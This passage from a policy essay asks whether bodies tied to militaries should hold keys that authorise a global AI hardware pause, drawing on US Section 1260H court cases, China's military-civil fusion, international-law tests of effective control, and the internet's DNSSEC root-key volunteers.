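A rule for key holders could not copy the last item, because it would let one country's defense secretary disqualify any body at will.

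Congress widened the criteria in December 2024. According to Garcia, the amendments extended the criteria to cover companies affiliated with the PLA or with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds the state's shares in many of China's largest companies. They also covered companies the Chinese government had named a "Single Champion", a title for manufacturers that lead a narrow market. The defense secretary must now also publish a reason for each listing.

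The amendments extended the test from ties with the military to ties with the state. There is a reasonable case for this, since civil-military fusion gives civilian bodies a part in defence policy. SASTIND, for example, comes under the industry ministry, so an investigator who looked only for army contracts would miss many defence ties. But the Chinese state owns or supports so much of the economy that few large companies could show they had no tie to it.

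### The June 2026 list

Published counts of the companies on the US list of Chinese military companies differ. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (June 2026) has about 80 main entries, many with subsidiaries, and gives no total. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) gives a total of 188 firms, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* gives about 200, roughly 65 of them new. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) counts only parent companies and reports more than twenty additions.

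Most of the published reasons are one or two sentences long. Only about 25 of the main entries cite a link to the PLA or the People's Armed Police. Nearly 50 cite only SASAC, the industry ministry, an official award or a fusion zone, including the entries for three of the best-known companies.

| Company | Main business | Affiliations given | Why it counts as a fusion contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
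| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | SASAC, indirectly | Affiliation with the industry ministry |
| Baidu | Internet search and AI | SASAC, indirectly | Affiliation with the industry ministry |
| BYD | Electric cars | SASAC, directly and indirectly; the industry ministry, indirectly | Affiliation with the industry ministry; location in a fusion zone or affiliation with one |

The entries for Alibaba and Baidu are identical apart from the names. Neither specifies the type of affiliation, which could be a state fund's shareholding, a joint research project or something more serious.

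Alibaba denies any military ties and sued in June. In October it won an injunction against a rule that penalized defence contractors for sharing its lobbyists. The company stayed on the Pentagon's list, however, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) reports that the court wanted to examine the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the listing itself. The public therefore still can't tell how strong any military ties Alibaba has are.

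The published reasons can also understate a company's military role. China State Shipbuilding Corporation builds warships for the Chinese navy, but the only reason given for listing it is that SASAC indirectly owns it. The entry for CRRC, which makes trains, gives the same reason. A test that records only whether a tie exists would treat the two companies alike.

China's government rejects the US practice of listing Chinese firms as military companies. People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. listing certain Chinese firms as "military companies"* (2026) carries a commerce ministry statement accusing the United States of continually stretching the concept of national security. Beijing would be expected to say this whatever the merits, but its objection matters here because a key-holder rule, unlike a procurement list, would need China's acceptance.

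### What the court required in the Hesai case

Hesai is a Chinese company that makes lidar, a laser sensor that maps its surroundings in three dimensions, mainly for self-driving cars and driver assistance. The Defense Department claimed that Hesai met four of the criteria for a fusion contributor. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the listing after deciding only one of those four criteria.

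Hesai had built or planned development centres in industrial zones in Chongqing and Shanghai's Jiading district. Local documents for both zones promoted cooperation between military and civilian industry, known as military-civil fusion, alongside ordinary economic development. Hesai argued that the evidence did not show that the whole of either zone was devoted to fusion, and that being located in one should not be enough anyway. The court held that, under the statute's wording, residence in such a zone was enough to make a company a fusion contributor.

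The court then asked whether Hesai contributed "to the Chinese defense industrial base". The Defense Department argued that any fusion contributor automatically did. Hesai argued that only companies supplying the Chinese government or military for defence purposes did. The court rejected both readings, along with the Department's fallback argument that any product with both civilian and military uses was enough, because almost every product has both. It settled on a test of whether the product or technology has "substantial military application or benefit", even if the Chinese military does not use that company's version. The court was persuaded that the Department must at some point find a "meaningful connection" to the Chinese military.

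In practice this safeguard was fairly weak, because the "meaningful connection" rested largely on facts about lidar in general. The Department's main evidence was one article on the website Defense One about the military uses of lidar and Hesai's growing share of the market. The court also gave some weight to two research projects Hesai had carried out with Chinese government agencies. Hesai's chief executive had sworn that the company never designed its lidar to military specifications, but the Department considered this irrelevant, and the court found that it did not directly contradict the Department's findings.

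By the same reasoning, a company that trained advanced AI could count as tied to a defence establishment without ever dealing with an army, because advanced AI plainly has substantial military applications. A body that only guarded a key and signed a weekly message would be less likely to count, because it would make nothing an army could use.

The lower court's reading of the statute is no longer secure. An appeals court reversed the judgment in August 2026 because the Defense Department had relisted Hesai without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. The appeals court did not rule on the statute's meaning, and it left the listing in place (Garcia, 2026, *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*).

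### Ordinary and foreign companies in the same zones

Hesai also argued that the zone criterion led to an absurd result, because potentially thousands of international companies, including Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm, would qualify by having premises in such zones. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought the argument had "some logical appeal" but found nothing in the statute that exempted the subsidiaries of American or international companies.

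The government replied that it did not have to list a company for being in a zone if the company failed the other criteria, in particular if it did not contribute to China's defence industrial base. This answer is sensible, but it relies on a separate contribution requirement, and the Department mainly argued in the same case that no such requirement existed. Without one, only officials' discretion would keep Volvo off the list.

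The drone maker DJI complained in its own appeal that the Department had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, and Garcia answered that officials need not investigate every similar company before listing one. That may be acceptable for procurement, because the Pentagon can buy drones from somebody else if it wrongly excludes one maker. But few bodies could hold an AI key, and a broad test would probably turn up something against each of them, so whoever decided which candidates to investigate could largely decide who got the key. A fair test would have to examine every candidate to the same depth, and no single country's defence ministry could run it.

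Counting official awards as ties would let a government disqualify an inconvenient key holder by giving it an award. The Chinese government, for example, decides who becomes a Single Champion. The rule should count only benefits that the body has knowingly accepted and could have refused.

### Applying the same criteria to Western bodies

If we replace each Chinese institution in Section 1260H with its nearest Western equivalent, the criteria cover many respected civilian bodies. The comparison is inexact because no Western country has a policy quite like civil-military fusion.

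Many universities would fail a test based on defence ties. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, a Defense Department research centre that spends more than $1 billion a year. Johns Hopkins University runs the Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the military. Most universities have smaller ties, but the Defense Department is the second-largest federal funder of American university research, after the Department of Health and Human Services. If "research partnerships and projects" counted as affiliation, as they do for ties to China's industry ministry, almost every major American research university would be affiliated with the military.

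The leading AI companies would also fail this test. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Buterin's complaint about exemptions covers companies that cooperate closely with the military, so he would probably welcome their exclusion. Even without defence ties, an AI company would be a poor key holder because it would lose money during a pause.

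Government AI institutes are a harder case because they are among the few public bodies that have tested the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian department and would pass the status test. But when the government gave it that name in February 2025, it also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The American institute belongs to the Department of Commerce, and in November 2024 it set up a taskforce on AI and national security whose members included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. Both would fail a test based on affiliation, even though they may need defence experts to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

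Judging companies by state shareholding gives even odder results. The French state's holding agency owns shares in the defence companies Thales and Safran, and also in the telephone company Orange. If a link to SASAC, China's state-asset agency, makes a Chinese company military, a link to the French agency should make Orange military too.

CERN may be the clearest sign that the criteria are too broad. It would fail a test that counted research partnerships with any ministry that does military work, because the US Department of Energy, which makes nuclear warheads, was a major partner in building the Large Hadron Collider. Yet CERN's founding convention forbids work for military requirements, and few people worried about military influence over AI would see CERN as the problem.

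### Whether any capable body would pass

Criteria this broad would probably exclude every established institution with the relevant expertise. A new foundation with its own endowment could meet them when it was founded, but it would need people who understood advanced AI, and most of those people have worked at the universities, companies and institutes that the criteria would exclude. If the foundation took their advice without hiring them, it would have no formal tie to a defence establishment but would still rely on people with such ties.

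A key holder may not need much expertise of its own, though. It has to guard a key, understand evidence that others present and decide whether to sign. A court does something similar when it hears expert witnesses from both sides. The foundation could publish its advisers' defence ties and make sure the advisers don't all depend on the same government. This seems better than requiring everyone involved to be free of ties, which would exclude most of the people able to recognise the danger.

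A narrower test would also help. It could count only the key holder's own dealings with armed forces, defence ministries and weapons programmes, and ignore links through a third body. CERN would then have a good chance of passing, because the Energy Department's warhead work would no longer count against it, although any direct work with a weapons laboratory would still need checking. The drawback is that a ministry could hide its money by sending it through a civilian agency or a private foundation. Section 1260H covers indirect ties for this reason, and a key-holder rule would probably need to trace such ties back at least one step when the original source was a defence body.

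### Setting a minimum size for a tie

The case of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug firms, shows why the size of an ownership stake matters. The Defense Department listed it in June 2026, partly because SASAC supposedly owned some of it indirectly. According to Ropes & Gray, officials relied on a web posting for the claim that an aerospace company under SASAC held 5.32 percent of WuXi. But that figure was the share of one investment fund's portfolio invested in WuXi stock. The actual holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company.

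The other evidence was also slight. The only support for a link to the PLA was that a WuXi subsidiary had served as an outside laboratory for a PLA hospital study whose applicant was a European drug company. In August a federal judge barred the Department from enforcing the listing while the case continued. Zhang (2026) reports in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*) that the Department removed the company in November but kept the right to list it again.

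A rule that counted only state shareholdings of at least 1 percent would have excluded WuXi's real one but not the mistaken figure of 5.32 percent. A threshold therefore helps only if officials get the numbers right, including the total used to calculate each percentage.

The most useful percentage for judging a key holder is the share of its income that comes from defence sources, because this measures how much it could lose by refusing to sign. Suppose a university gets $200 million of its $4 billion income from defence sources, or 5 percent, and a small institute gets $4 million of its $20 million, or 20 percent. Under a 10 percent limit, the university would pass and the institute would fail, although the university receives fifty times as much defence money.

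That is reasonable if the worry is financial pressure, but the average can hide a unit that depends on defence money. For example, the staff who guard the university's key might work in a laboratory funded entirely by defence contracts. The test should therefore apply to the unit that makes the decision as well as to the whole organisation.

The size of a contract can mislead in the same way. Google's award of up to $200 million is less than a tenth of one percent of its annual revenue, so Google would pass almost any test based on income. But such a test wouldn't measure the company's interest in future contracts and good relations with the government.

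Reserves may be a better guide than income alone. To replace its defence funding throughout a two-year pause, a body needs reserves of about twice what it receives from defence sources each year. The small institute would need $8 million, which a treaty could require its members to provide before the institute received a key. The tie would remain, but the threat to cut off funding would be much weaker.

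Some ties can't be measured in money. A defence ministry might give a body access to secret information or let it use the ministry's computers without paying it. An assessor would have to list these ties separately and judge whether the body could still do its job if the ministry withdrew them.

### Results for the four test cases

The table compares a broad test, which counts any affiliation, with a narrower one that counts only substantial dependence on defence funding.

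| Body | Any affiliation | Substantial dependence on defence funding |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Fails | Probably passes |
| US Department of Energy | Fails | Fails |
| China National Space Administration | Fails | Unclear |
| Root-key volunteers | Depends on each person's employer | Depends on each person's income |

The IAEA fails the broad test because it works with weapons laboratories. Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, has trained IAEA inspectors for decades. The training helps them recognise the materials they are looking for, so ending it would make the agency more independent but worse at its work. The agency would probably pass the narrower test, because its regular budget comes from its member states and is not tied to defence ministries.

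The Department of Energy fails both tests. About half of its budget goes to the NNSA, its warhead agency.

China's space agency formally passed the status test, but it works under SASTIND, which Section 1260H names. NASA would fail the broad test too, because it shares projects and facilities with the US military. The narrower test might distinguish the two agencies, but China publishes no detailed budget for its space agency. Treating missing accounts as a failure would press China to publish them, but it would also favour countries with open budgets. Beijing could fairly complain that the rule measured openness as well as military ties.

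Section 1260H would not cover the root-key volunteers, because it does not apply to individuals. An equivalent rule for them would have to examine their employers and sources of income. It should probably ignore the system they serve. The US military operates two of the internet's 13 root servers, so a loose definition of "affiliated" could disqualify every volunteer. The case for excluding a volunteer whose salary comes from a defence contractor is much stronger, because that person could lose their job for refusing to take part.

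## Judging a key holder by who can direct it

Under the control test, a key holder is military-affiliated if a military, or a state acting for military ends, can direct its decisions. An outside party can direct a key holder if it can order the holder to sign or not to sign, and can enforce that order.

This test comes closest to Buterin's reason for wanting the clause, which is that somebody must be able to start a pause when armies want their machines on. An institute that employs retired officers and takes a defence grant would fail a strict ties test, but it could still start a pause if nobody could dismiss its directors for refusing to sign. A civilian agency with a peaceful charter and no defence money would pass both the status test and the ties test. But if a president who also commands the army can dismiss the agency's head, the president could end its refusal in an afternoon by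 appointing someone else.

The answer also depends on who holds the other keys. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, a state can prevent a pause from ever starting only if it can direct all three holders. The non-military holder therefore needs to be someone the governments behind the other two cannot direct. A Chinese civilian agency would add no protection if a Chinese military body held another key and Beijing could also direct the third holder. If two American military bodies held the other keys, the same agency would be a check on Washington, though hardly a neutral one.

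American judges and international lawyers both use the phrase "effective control" when they try to define this kind of control, but they mean different things by it.

### Effective control of a company

In January 2021 the US Defense Department listed Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company". It acted under Section 1237, a forerunner of Section 1260H that covered companies "owned or controlled by, or affiliated with" the PLA or a Chinese ministry. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the Department's two-page memo relied on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and on an award to its founder, Lei Jun, that the Department linked to China's industry ministry. More than 500 entrepreneurs, including a chilli sauce maker, had received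 the same award.

The Defense Department accepted that no army or ministry owned or controlled Xiaomi, so the case depended on the meaning of "affiliated with". The Department quoted two dictionaries to argue that a company could be affiliated with the Chinese military through a "common purpose", "shared characteristics" or a close association. Xiaomi argued that two bodies are affiliated only if one effectively controls the other or the same owner controls both. The court chose Xiaomi's definition, partly because the Department's own regulations define an affiliate in much the same way.

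On that reading the answer was easy, because Lei and another co-founder held three-quarters of the votes and the evidence indicated that neither belonged to the armed forces, the security services or the government. The court blocked the listing in March, and in May the Department agreed to drop it, according to *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021). Linklaters' *The Xiaomi States* describes a similar ruling for Luokung, a Chinese mapping company. That ruling also relied on the company's private ownership and the government's lack of effective control.

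Under this reading, outsiders could often judge a key holder by checking who holds the votes and appoints the directors. Awards and shared technology would not count, because they show little about who gives orders. But this test may miss the kind of control that matters most for a signature. The court examined who controlled Xiaomi as a business. It didn't decide whether Beijing could use the law to make those two businesspeople act against their will. The presidential order behind the investment ban on Xiaomi claimed that China compels civilian companies to support its military and intelligence work. If a power to compel counted as effective control, Xiaomi would have lost, and so would almost any other company in China.

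### How "affiliated with" came to mean association

The lidar maker Hesai made the "effective control" argument again in its own case. Export Compliance Daily's *US Defends DOD's Definition of Affiliation in Designating Chinese Military Companies* reports that the government answered that even second- and third-hand connections could count if together they amounted to a common purpose, shared characteristics or a close association. The government also cited Congress's recent definition of "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association".

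Under the older text that applied to Hesai's case, a company's link to the PLA counted only if the PLA owned or controlled the company or the company acted on its behalf, whereas affiliation with the industry ministry was enough. Hesai called it absurd that ties to a civilian ministry could get a company listed more easily than ties to the military. The Justice Department replied that Congress had intended this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the listing because Hesai had premises in a fusion zone, so it never decided what "affiliated with" meant. It also noted that the law in the Xiaomi and Luokung cases had not mentioned civil-military fusion.

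Congress has since removed the oddity by loosening the test for the PLA. *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, traces the change. The 1998 law covered companies that the PLA owned or controlled and those named in certain intelligence publications. In 2004 Congress added companies affiliated with the PLA or a ministry, because it thought the law was missing firms that helped modernise China's forces. Section 1260H dropped affiliation with the PLA in 2021. The December 2024 amendments restored it with the new definition and added the police and border control to the list of Chinese bodies.

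The case of WuXi, the drug-research company, shows that an organisation can be associated with another without being under its control. WuXi's founder and controlling shareholder, Ge Li, is a US citizen, as are most of its directors and executive managers. American customers provided about 70 percent of its revenue in 2025. The Department nevertheless called WuXi indirectly affiliated with SASTIND, China's defence-industry administration, because WuXi had allegedly carried out five studies, or sets of studies, with universities that SASTIND supervises. A joint study would not give anyone the power to direct WuXi. The court found all three of the Department's grounds factually deficient, as Ropes & Gray explain, but that was a ruling on the evidence, and the broad definition is still in the statute.

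A key-holder rule that copied this definition would amount to the ties test. American officials and judges have now used "affiliated" to mean both control and association, so drafters who mean control should write "control" and specify who must not have it.

### Effective control of a single act

International lawyers face a similar problem when a state denies responsibility for the actions of a supposedly separate body. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual answer in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does counts as an act of the state. Article 5 adds bodies that are not organs but exercise governmental authority under domestic law. Article 8 covers everyone else and makes the state responsible if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

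The International Court of Justice had already taken a strict view of such control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser standard, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the International Court kept its stricter one in 2007.

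Effective control means a standing power over a company in the Xiaomi ruling, but control of a particular operation in the Nicaragua case. A company with no state shareholders could still carry out one task on a ministry's orders. A state can also own a company without directing what it does on a given day, and under the Commission's commentary, ownership alone does not make the company's conduct the state's.

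Article 8 fits Buterin's proposal better than company law does, because the worry is about one act, the weekly signature. But lawyers apply it after the event, when they may have evidence of an instruction. Someone choosing a key holder has to predict whether an instruction will come during the life of the chips. Article 4 is easier to apply in advance, but under it any national agency is an organ of its state, whether it is a weather service or an army. A key-holder rule based on it would exclude every national agency.

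### How civil-military fusion works

China is the most important country for this test because it has openly tried to make its civilian institutions useful to its armed forces. Xi Jinping made civil-military fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission, chaired by Xi, to run it. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. An American president also heads both the civilian agencies and the armed forces, but the PLA is the army of a party that has members and committees throughout civilian life.

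Ordinary ministries do much of the work of preparing China for mobilisation. One is the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. The Pentagon describes it as part of the military planning apparatus, because it does the economic planning for the body that prepares the country for mobilisation and is connected to the Central Military Commission. Garcia records that the drone maker DJI did not dispute that description in its appeal.

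SASTIND, the defence-industry administration, is more directly involved in weapons. It coordinates research into arms, nuclear equipment and aviation, and it supervises the China Atomic Energy Authority and the space agency. Zhang Kejian headed all three bodies for several years, until 2025.

Much of the activity is offering money. In December 2020 the planning commission recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". According to the news article the Pentagon relied on, such centres receive tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 5 to 15 million yuan. DJI denied receiving any assistance through the title, but the appeals court let the Pentagon infer that it had. But a benefit shared by 1,636 organisations is weak evidence that the state commands any of them. The Pentagon may have better evidence. It redacted its entire explanation of what DJI contributes to China's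 defence industry, and the court sent that question back to the lower court, which may examine the secret version.

Local governments offer a similar bargain. According to an article about Jiading, one of the two zones in the Hesai case, an official said that the defence industry brings core technologies while local districts bring space, capital and talent. Companies may join such an arrangement just for the cheap land.

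Party committees are a more serious worry for a key holder. The party's rules call for a branch wherever three or more full members work, including in private companies. In a government agency, a leading group of party members takes the main decisions. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major questions before the board does. The influence of party committees in private companies varies widely, and some do little beyond organising study sessions. But party members who help to guard a key would be subject to party discipline, and they could not easily refuse a party instruction by pointing to the organisation's charter. Because the instruction would come from inside the organisation, it would not have to leave a contract or grant for outsiders to find.

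Chinese law adds formal duties. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. The article covers only intelligence work, so a demand to sign a permission for AI hardware would stretch it, although foreign critics often read it as a power to order any company to do anything. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 may be a greater threat to a key holder. Once the state declares a mobilisation, organisations and individuals must accept the requisition of civilian resources. This power depends on a declared emergency, but an AI pause that shut down the army's data centres could well lead to one.

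### Whether fusion leaves any civilian bodies in China

The 2020 presidential order that blocked investment in listed companies described them as "ostensibly private and civilian". If that were true of Chinese institutions in general, they would all fail the control test, and applying it to them one at a time would be pointless.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai dispute this picture in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that fusion is partly an aspiration, and that the effort Beijing puts into it is a sign of how separate the defence industry and the civilian economy still are. China's leaders promote fusion because of this long-standing separation, and because they admire how the American military draws on universities and private companies. The policy also runs into bureaucratic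 obstacles.

Newer evidence suggests that some of the aspiration has come true. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts published between January 2023 and December 2024. It focuses on the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. State-owned defence groups and established research institutes were still among the biggest winners, but nearly three-quarters of the 338, or about 250, were what the study calls nontraditional vendors, which reported no state ownership.

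These numbers suggest that fusion is more than a slogan, since the PLA evidently buys AI from many private companies. They are much weaker evidence that the PLA can direct those companies, because a contract notice records a sale that the seller presumably wanted. Google also sells AI to a defence ministry, and few people conclude that American generals can direct the company. The notices also leave out classified work, companies that chose not to bid, and companies the PLA never approached.

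Military-civil fusion is therefore a good reason to examine a Chinese university or private company closely, but it is not enough to call it a branch of the army. The legal duties and party committees matter more to the control test than the contracts do. They apply even to companies that have never sold the PLA anything, so a Chinese organization with no military business could still find it very hard to refuse an order from the party leadership.

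### Powers to compel in the United States

American law also lets the government give orders to civilian bodies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, much of which Congress has to renew periodically, the president can require companies to fill orders needed for national defence before other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to order developers of the largest AI models to report on their training. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

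No court has decided whether signing a weekly permission would be a "service" under the Act. A president who wanted the country's data centres back on could claim that it was. The people guarding the key would then have to sign or risk prosecution before any court had ruled.

The government can act quickly against an AI company. In 2026, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq, it used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its models, Claude Mythos and Fable, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest, so it had to disable the models for everyone.

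That order stopped a service, while Buterin mainly fears an order to keep one going, but a key holder has to withstand both. Its signature would be useful only if machines worldwide received it, so officials who wanted to halt foreign computing might try to treat the signature as a restricted export. If they succeeded under a 3-of-3 rule, compute would stop everywhere, including in the United States. Moving the holder to London would not remove the risk, because Britain's Export Control Act 2002 grants similar powers, according to the Mondaq article.

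Governments can also pressure the body without giving it a direct order. On February 27, 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, the president told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic sued, and in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* a judge barred the agencies from carrying out the directive while the case continued. That ruling came on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, though it agreed that the case should be resolved quickly.

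A company can lose government customers and still control its own decisions, and Anthropic's resistance is some evidence that an American company can hold out. But Anthropic waited 27 days for its first ruling, and Xiaomi waited eight weeks. A key holder in Anthropic's position would have had to make three or four weekly decisions without a court's protection.

### Whether an unused power should disqualify

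Nearly every state has emergency powers over the people and property on its territory, so no organisation with an office and staff would pass a test that disqualified any key holder subject to such powers. If the test counted only the use of those powers, a body could pass for years and then obey the first order it received, just when its refusal was needed, and an order given in secret might never be counted.

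How dangerous a power to direct a key holder is depends on how it works in practice. The power is most dangerous if one official can use it within a week, the key holder must obey while it appeals, and the order can stay secret. It is much less dangerous if the key holder may lawfully keep refusing until an independent court has ruled in public.

By this standard, the United States and China differ more than the wording of their laws suggests. Xiaomi and WuXi, both Chinese companies, won injunctions against the Pentagon in American courts. In Hesai's successful appeal, Garcia rejected the argument that national security alone excused the Pentagon from showing its unclassified evidence in advance. There is no well-known case of a company winning a comparable dispute with the military or security services in a Chinese court. This is a fair reason to trust an American body more than a Chinese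 one of the same kind.

It would be a poor basis for an agreement, though. China's government would have to accept that American institutions pass and its own fail because American judges are independent, and it could point out that those judges say they defer heavily to the executive. In the WuXi case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described review of decisions about national security and foreign affairs as "extremely deferential", even though it ruled against the Pentagon.

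The two governments might find it easier to agree on specific legal protections than on whether to trust each other's courts. Each country that hosted a key holder could pass a law that exempted the holder's signature from emergency powers and let a refusal to sign stand until a final judgment. Companies under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would have to obey in the meantime. Such a law would help only where courts would enforce it against their own government, and a legislature could repeal it in an emergency. These weaknesses are the main argument for looking beyond national bodies.

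### How far immunity protects international staff

International organisations have protections that no national agency can match. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the secretary-general and staff must not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Under a 1946 convention, national courts cannot try UN officials for what they do in their official capacity, and national authorities may not search or requisition the organisation's property. The UN's specialised agencies and the IAEA have similar protections. If a state that had accepted these rules used the Defense Production Act or the National Intelligence Law to order such an official to sign, it would breach an international obligation.

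The immunity belongs to the organisation, and the secretary-general can waive it. States have also kept some power over their own citizens. When the United States joined the 1946 convention in 1970, it reserved the right to tax Americans who work for the UN and to call them up for national service. Officials on loan from a government have a further reason to listen to it, because they expect to return to their jobs there.

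Immunity may be of little use to an official who returns to their own country. Meng Hongwei, president of the police organisation Interpol, disappeared on a trip to China in 2018. Interpol soon received his resignation, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for bribery. Meng was also a Chinese vice-minister at the time, so his case isn't a clean test of how China treats international staff. But it suggests that nobody who guards a key should also hold a government post.

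Article 100 also leaves member states free to act through the organisation's own governing bodies. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the members voted him out 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal ruled the following year that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. If he had been refusing to sign permissions for AI hardware, his successor could have resumed signing more than a year before the ruling.

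International status therefore protects a key holder well against one government's police and courts, but less well against a government that can assemble a majority. Some people would call pressure from a majority legitimate, since it is hard to say who should overrule most of the world's governments if they want a pause to end. But fewer than half of the members who voted or abstained in 2002 supported the removal. A treaty could make such a removal harder by requiring two-thirds of all members to vote to dismiss a key holder's head, and by forbidding that vote during a pause.

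### Results for the four test cases

| Body | Who could direct its signature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A majority of the governments on its board | Passes, with conditions |
| US Department of Energy | The president, through the energy secretary | Fails |
| China National Space Administration | SASTIND and the party leadership | Fails |
| Root-key volunteers | Each volunteer's own government | Pass as a group if they are spread widely enough |

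The IAEA's Statute puts the director general under the control of a board of 35 governments. If every member voted and a simple majority were enough, 18 governments would have to agree before the board could order a signature. No army could arrange that alone, though a large alliance with some friendly governments might. A treaty could prevent this by giving the decision to the director general and barring the board from directing it. But then one person, whom no government could correct, would have a veto over the world's AI industry.

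The Department of Energy fails the control test even if we ignore its warheads, because the president can dismiss the energy secretary. NASA passed the status test but fails this one for the same reason. The American and Chinese space agencies therefore get the same result, which might make the control test easier to negotiate than one based on Section 1260H.

NASA and China's space agency fail the test for different reasons. NASA and the American armed forces have no common superior below the president. China's space agency answers to SASTIND, an administration that mainly handles defence industry but is part of a civilian ministry, and it depends on launch sites that the military runs. If the test counted only orders from a military body, both agencies could claim to pass. They fail only because it also counts a state acting for military ends, and a president or party leader does not have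 to reveal what an order is for.

The root-key volunteers have no common superior, but each lives under some government's laws. A signing ceremony needs at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to its site. A government that could compel three of them could therefore supply enough people for a ceremony, and one that could keep five away could prevent it. If no country had more than two of the seven, no government could do either through its own residents. But both secure sites are in the United States and are run by a Californian organisation, so American authorities could put pressure on the operator without approaching any volunteers. An AI key guarded this way would need its sites and operators, as well as its volunteers, to be spread across several countries.

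## Replacing the military test with another safeguard

A military connection may be the wrong reason to disqualify a key holder. The Swiss army fails the status test, but Switzerland is neutral and is not competing to build advanced AI, so its army would have little reason to keep the world's data centres running through an emergency. A chip maker with no defence customers could pass the tests of status, ties and control, even though it would lose a lot of money in a pause.

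Critics of the non-military clause could replace it in two ways. They could bar anyone with a stake in the decision, military or civilian, from holding a key. Or they could let militaries from rival states hold keys, so that each watches the others. The internet's root key, a cryptographic key that volunteers help to guard, is a working example of the first approach.

### What the root-key volunteers do

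The domain-name system translates website names into the numbers computers use to find each other. It originally had no strong way to prove that an answer was genuine, so engineers later added digital signatures. Signatures at each level of the system confirm the keys of the level below, and the root key is at the top. PTI, an affiliate of ICANN, operates the root key and uses it to approve a second key, which the company Verisign uses to sign the list of top-level domains.

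ICANN calls the volunteers trusted community representatives. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes two jobs:

- Fourteen cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure sites, hold physical keys to safe deposit boxes. The boxes contain smart cards that activate the device storing the root key. The officers attend a signing ceremony once or twice a year and report to the wider internet community on whether the staff ran it properly.
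- Seven recovery key share holders look after smart cards that can decrypt a backup of the root key after a disaster.

No volunteer can do anything with one card or one deposit-box key. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate the device and five of the seven recovery holders to restore the backup. The officers also need insiders to give them access. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room, and two controllers open the safes, so a signing takes at least seven people, three of them volunteers. Neither the insiders nor the volunteers can sign without the other group. Buterin's clause would create a similar balance between military and non-military key holders.

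The volunteers' job is easier than an AI key holder's in one important way, because they check that everyone follows the procedure and aren't expected to judge whether the internet should keep working.

The timetable would also have to change. Each root-key ceremony produces about three months of signatures. If AI key holders signed three months of weekly permissions in advance and handed them over, they could not start a pause until those permissions ran out. They would have to sign every week, which is a lot to ask of unpaid people who fly to the United States for each ceremony. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* expects an emergency ceremony to happen faster, about 48 to 72 hours after it is announced.

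### Who may not guard the root key

When ICANN recruited the first volunteers, it barred anyone "considered affiliated with ICANN, VeriSign or the U.S. Department of Commerce", according to its *Provisional Trusted Community Representatives* (2010). These bodies ran or supervised the root. DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010) records that ICANN operated the key on behalf of the Commerce Department, and Verisign maintained the root under an agreement with the US government. ICANN said it wanted to improve "confidence and acceptance" of the new signatures. People abroad would have had some reason to distrust them if only American insiders controlled the key.

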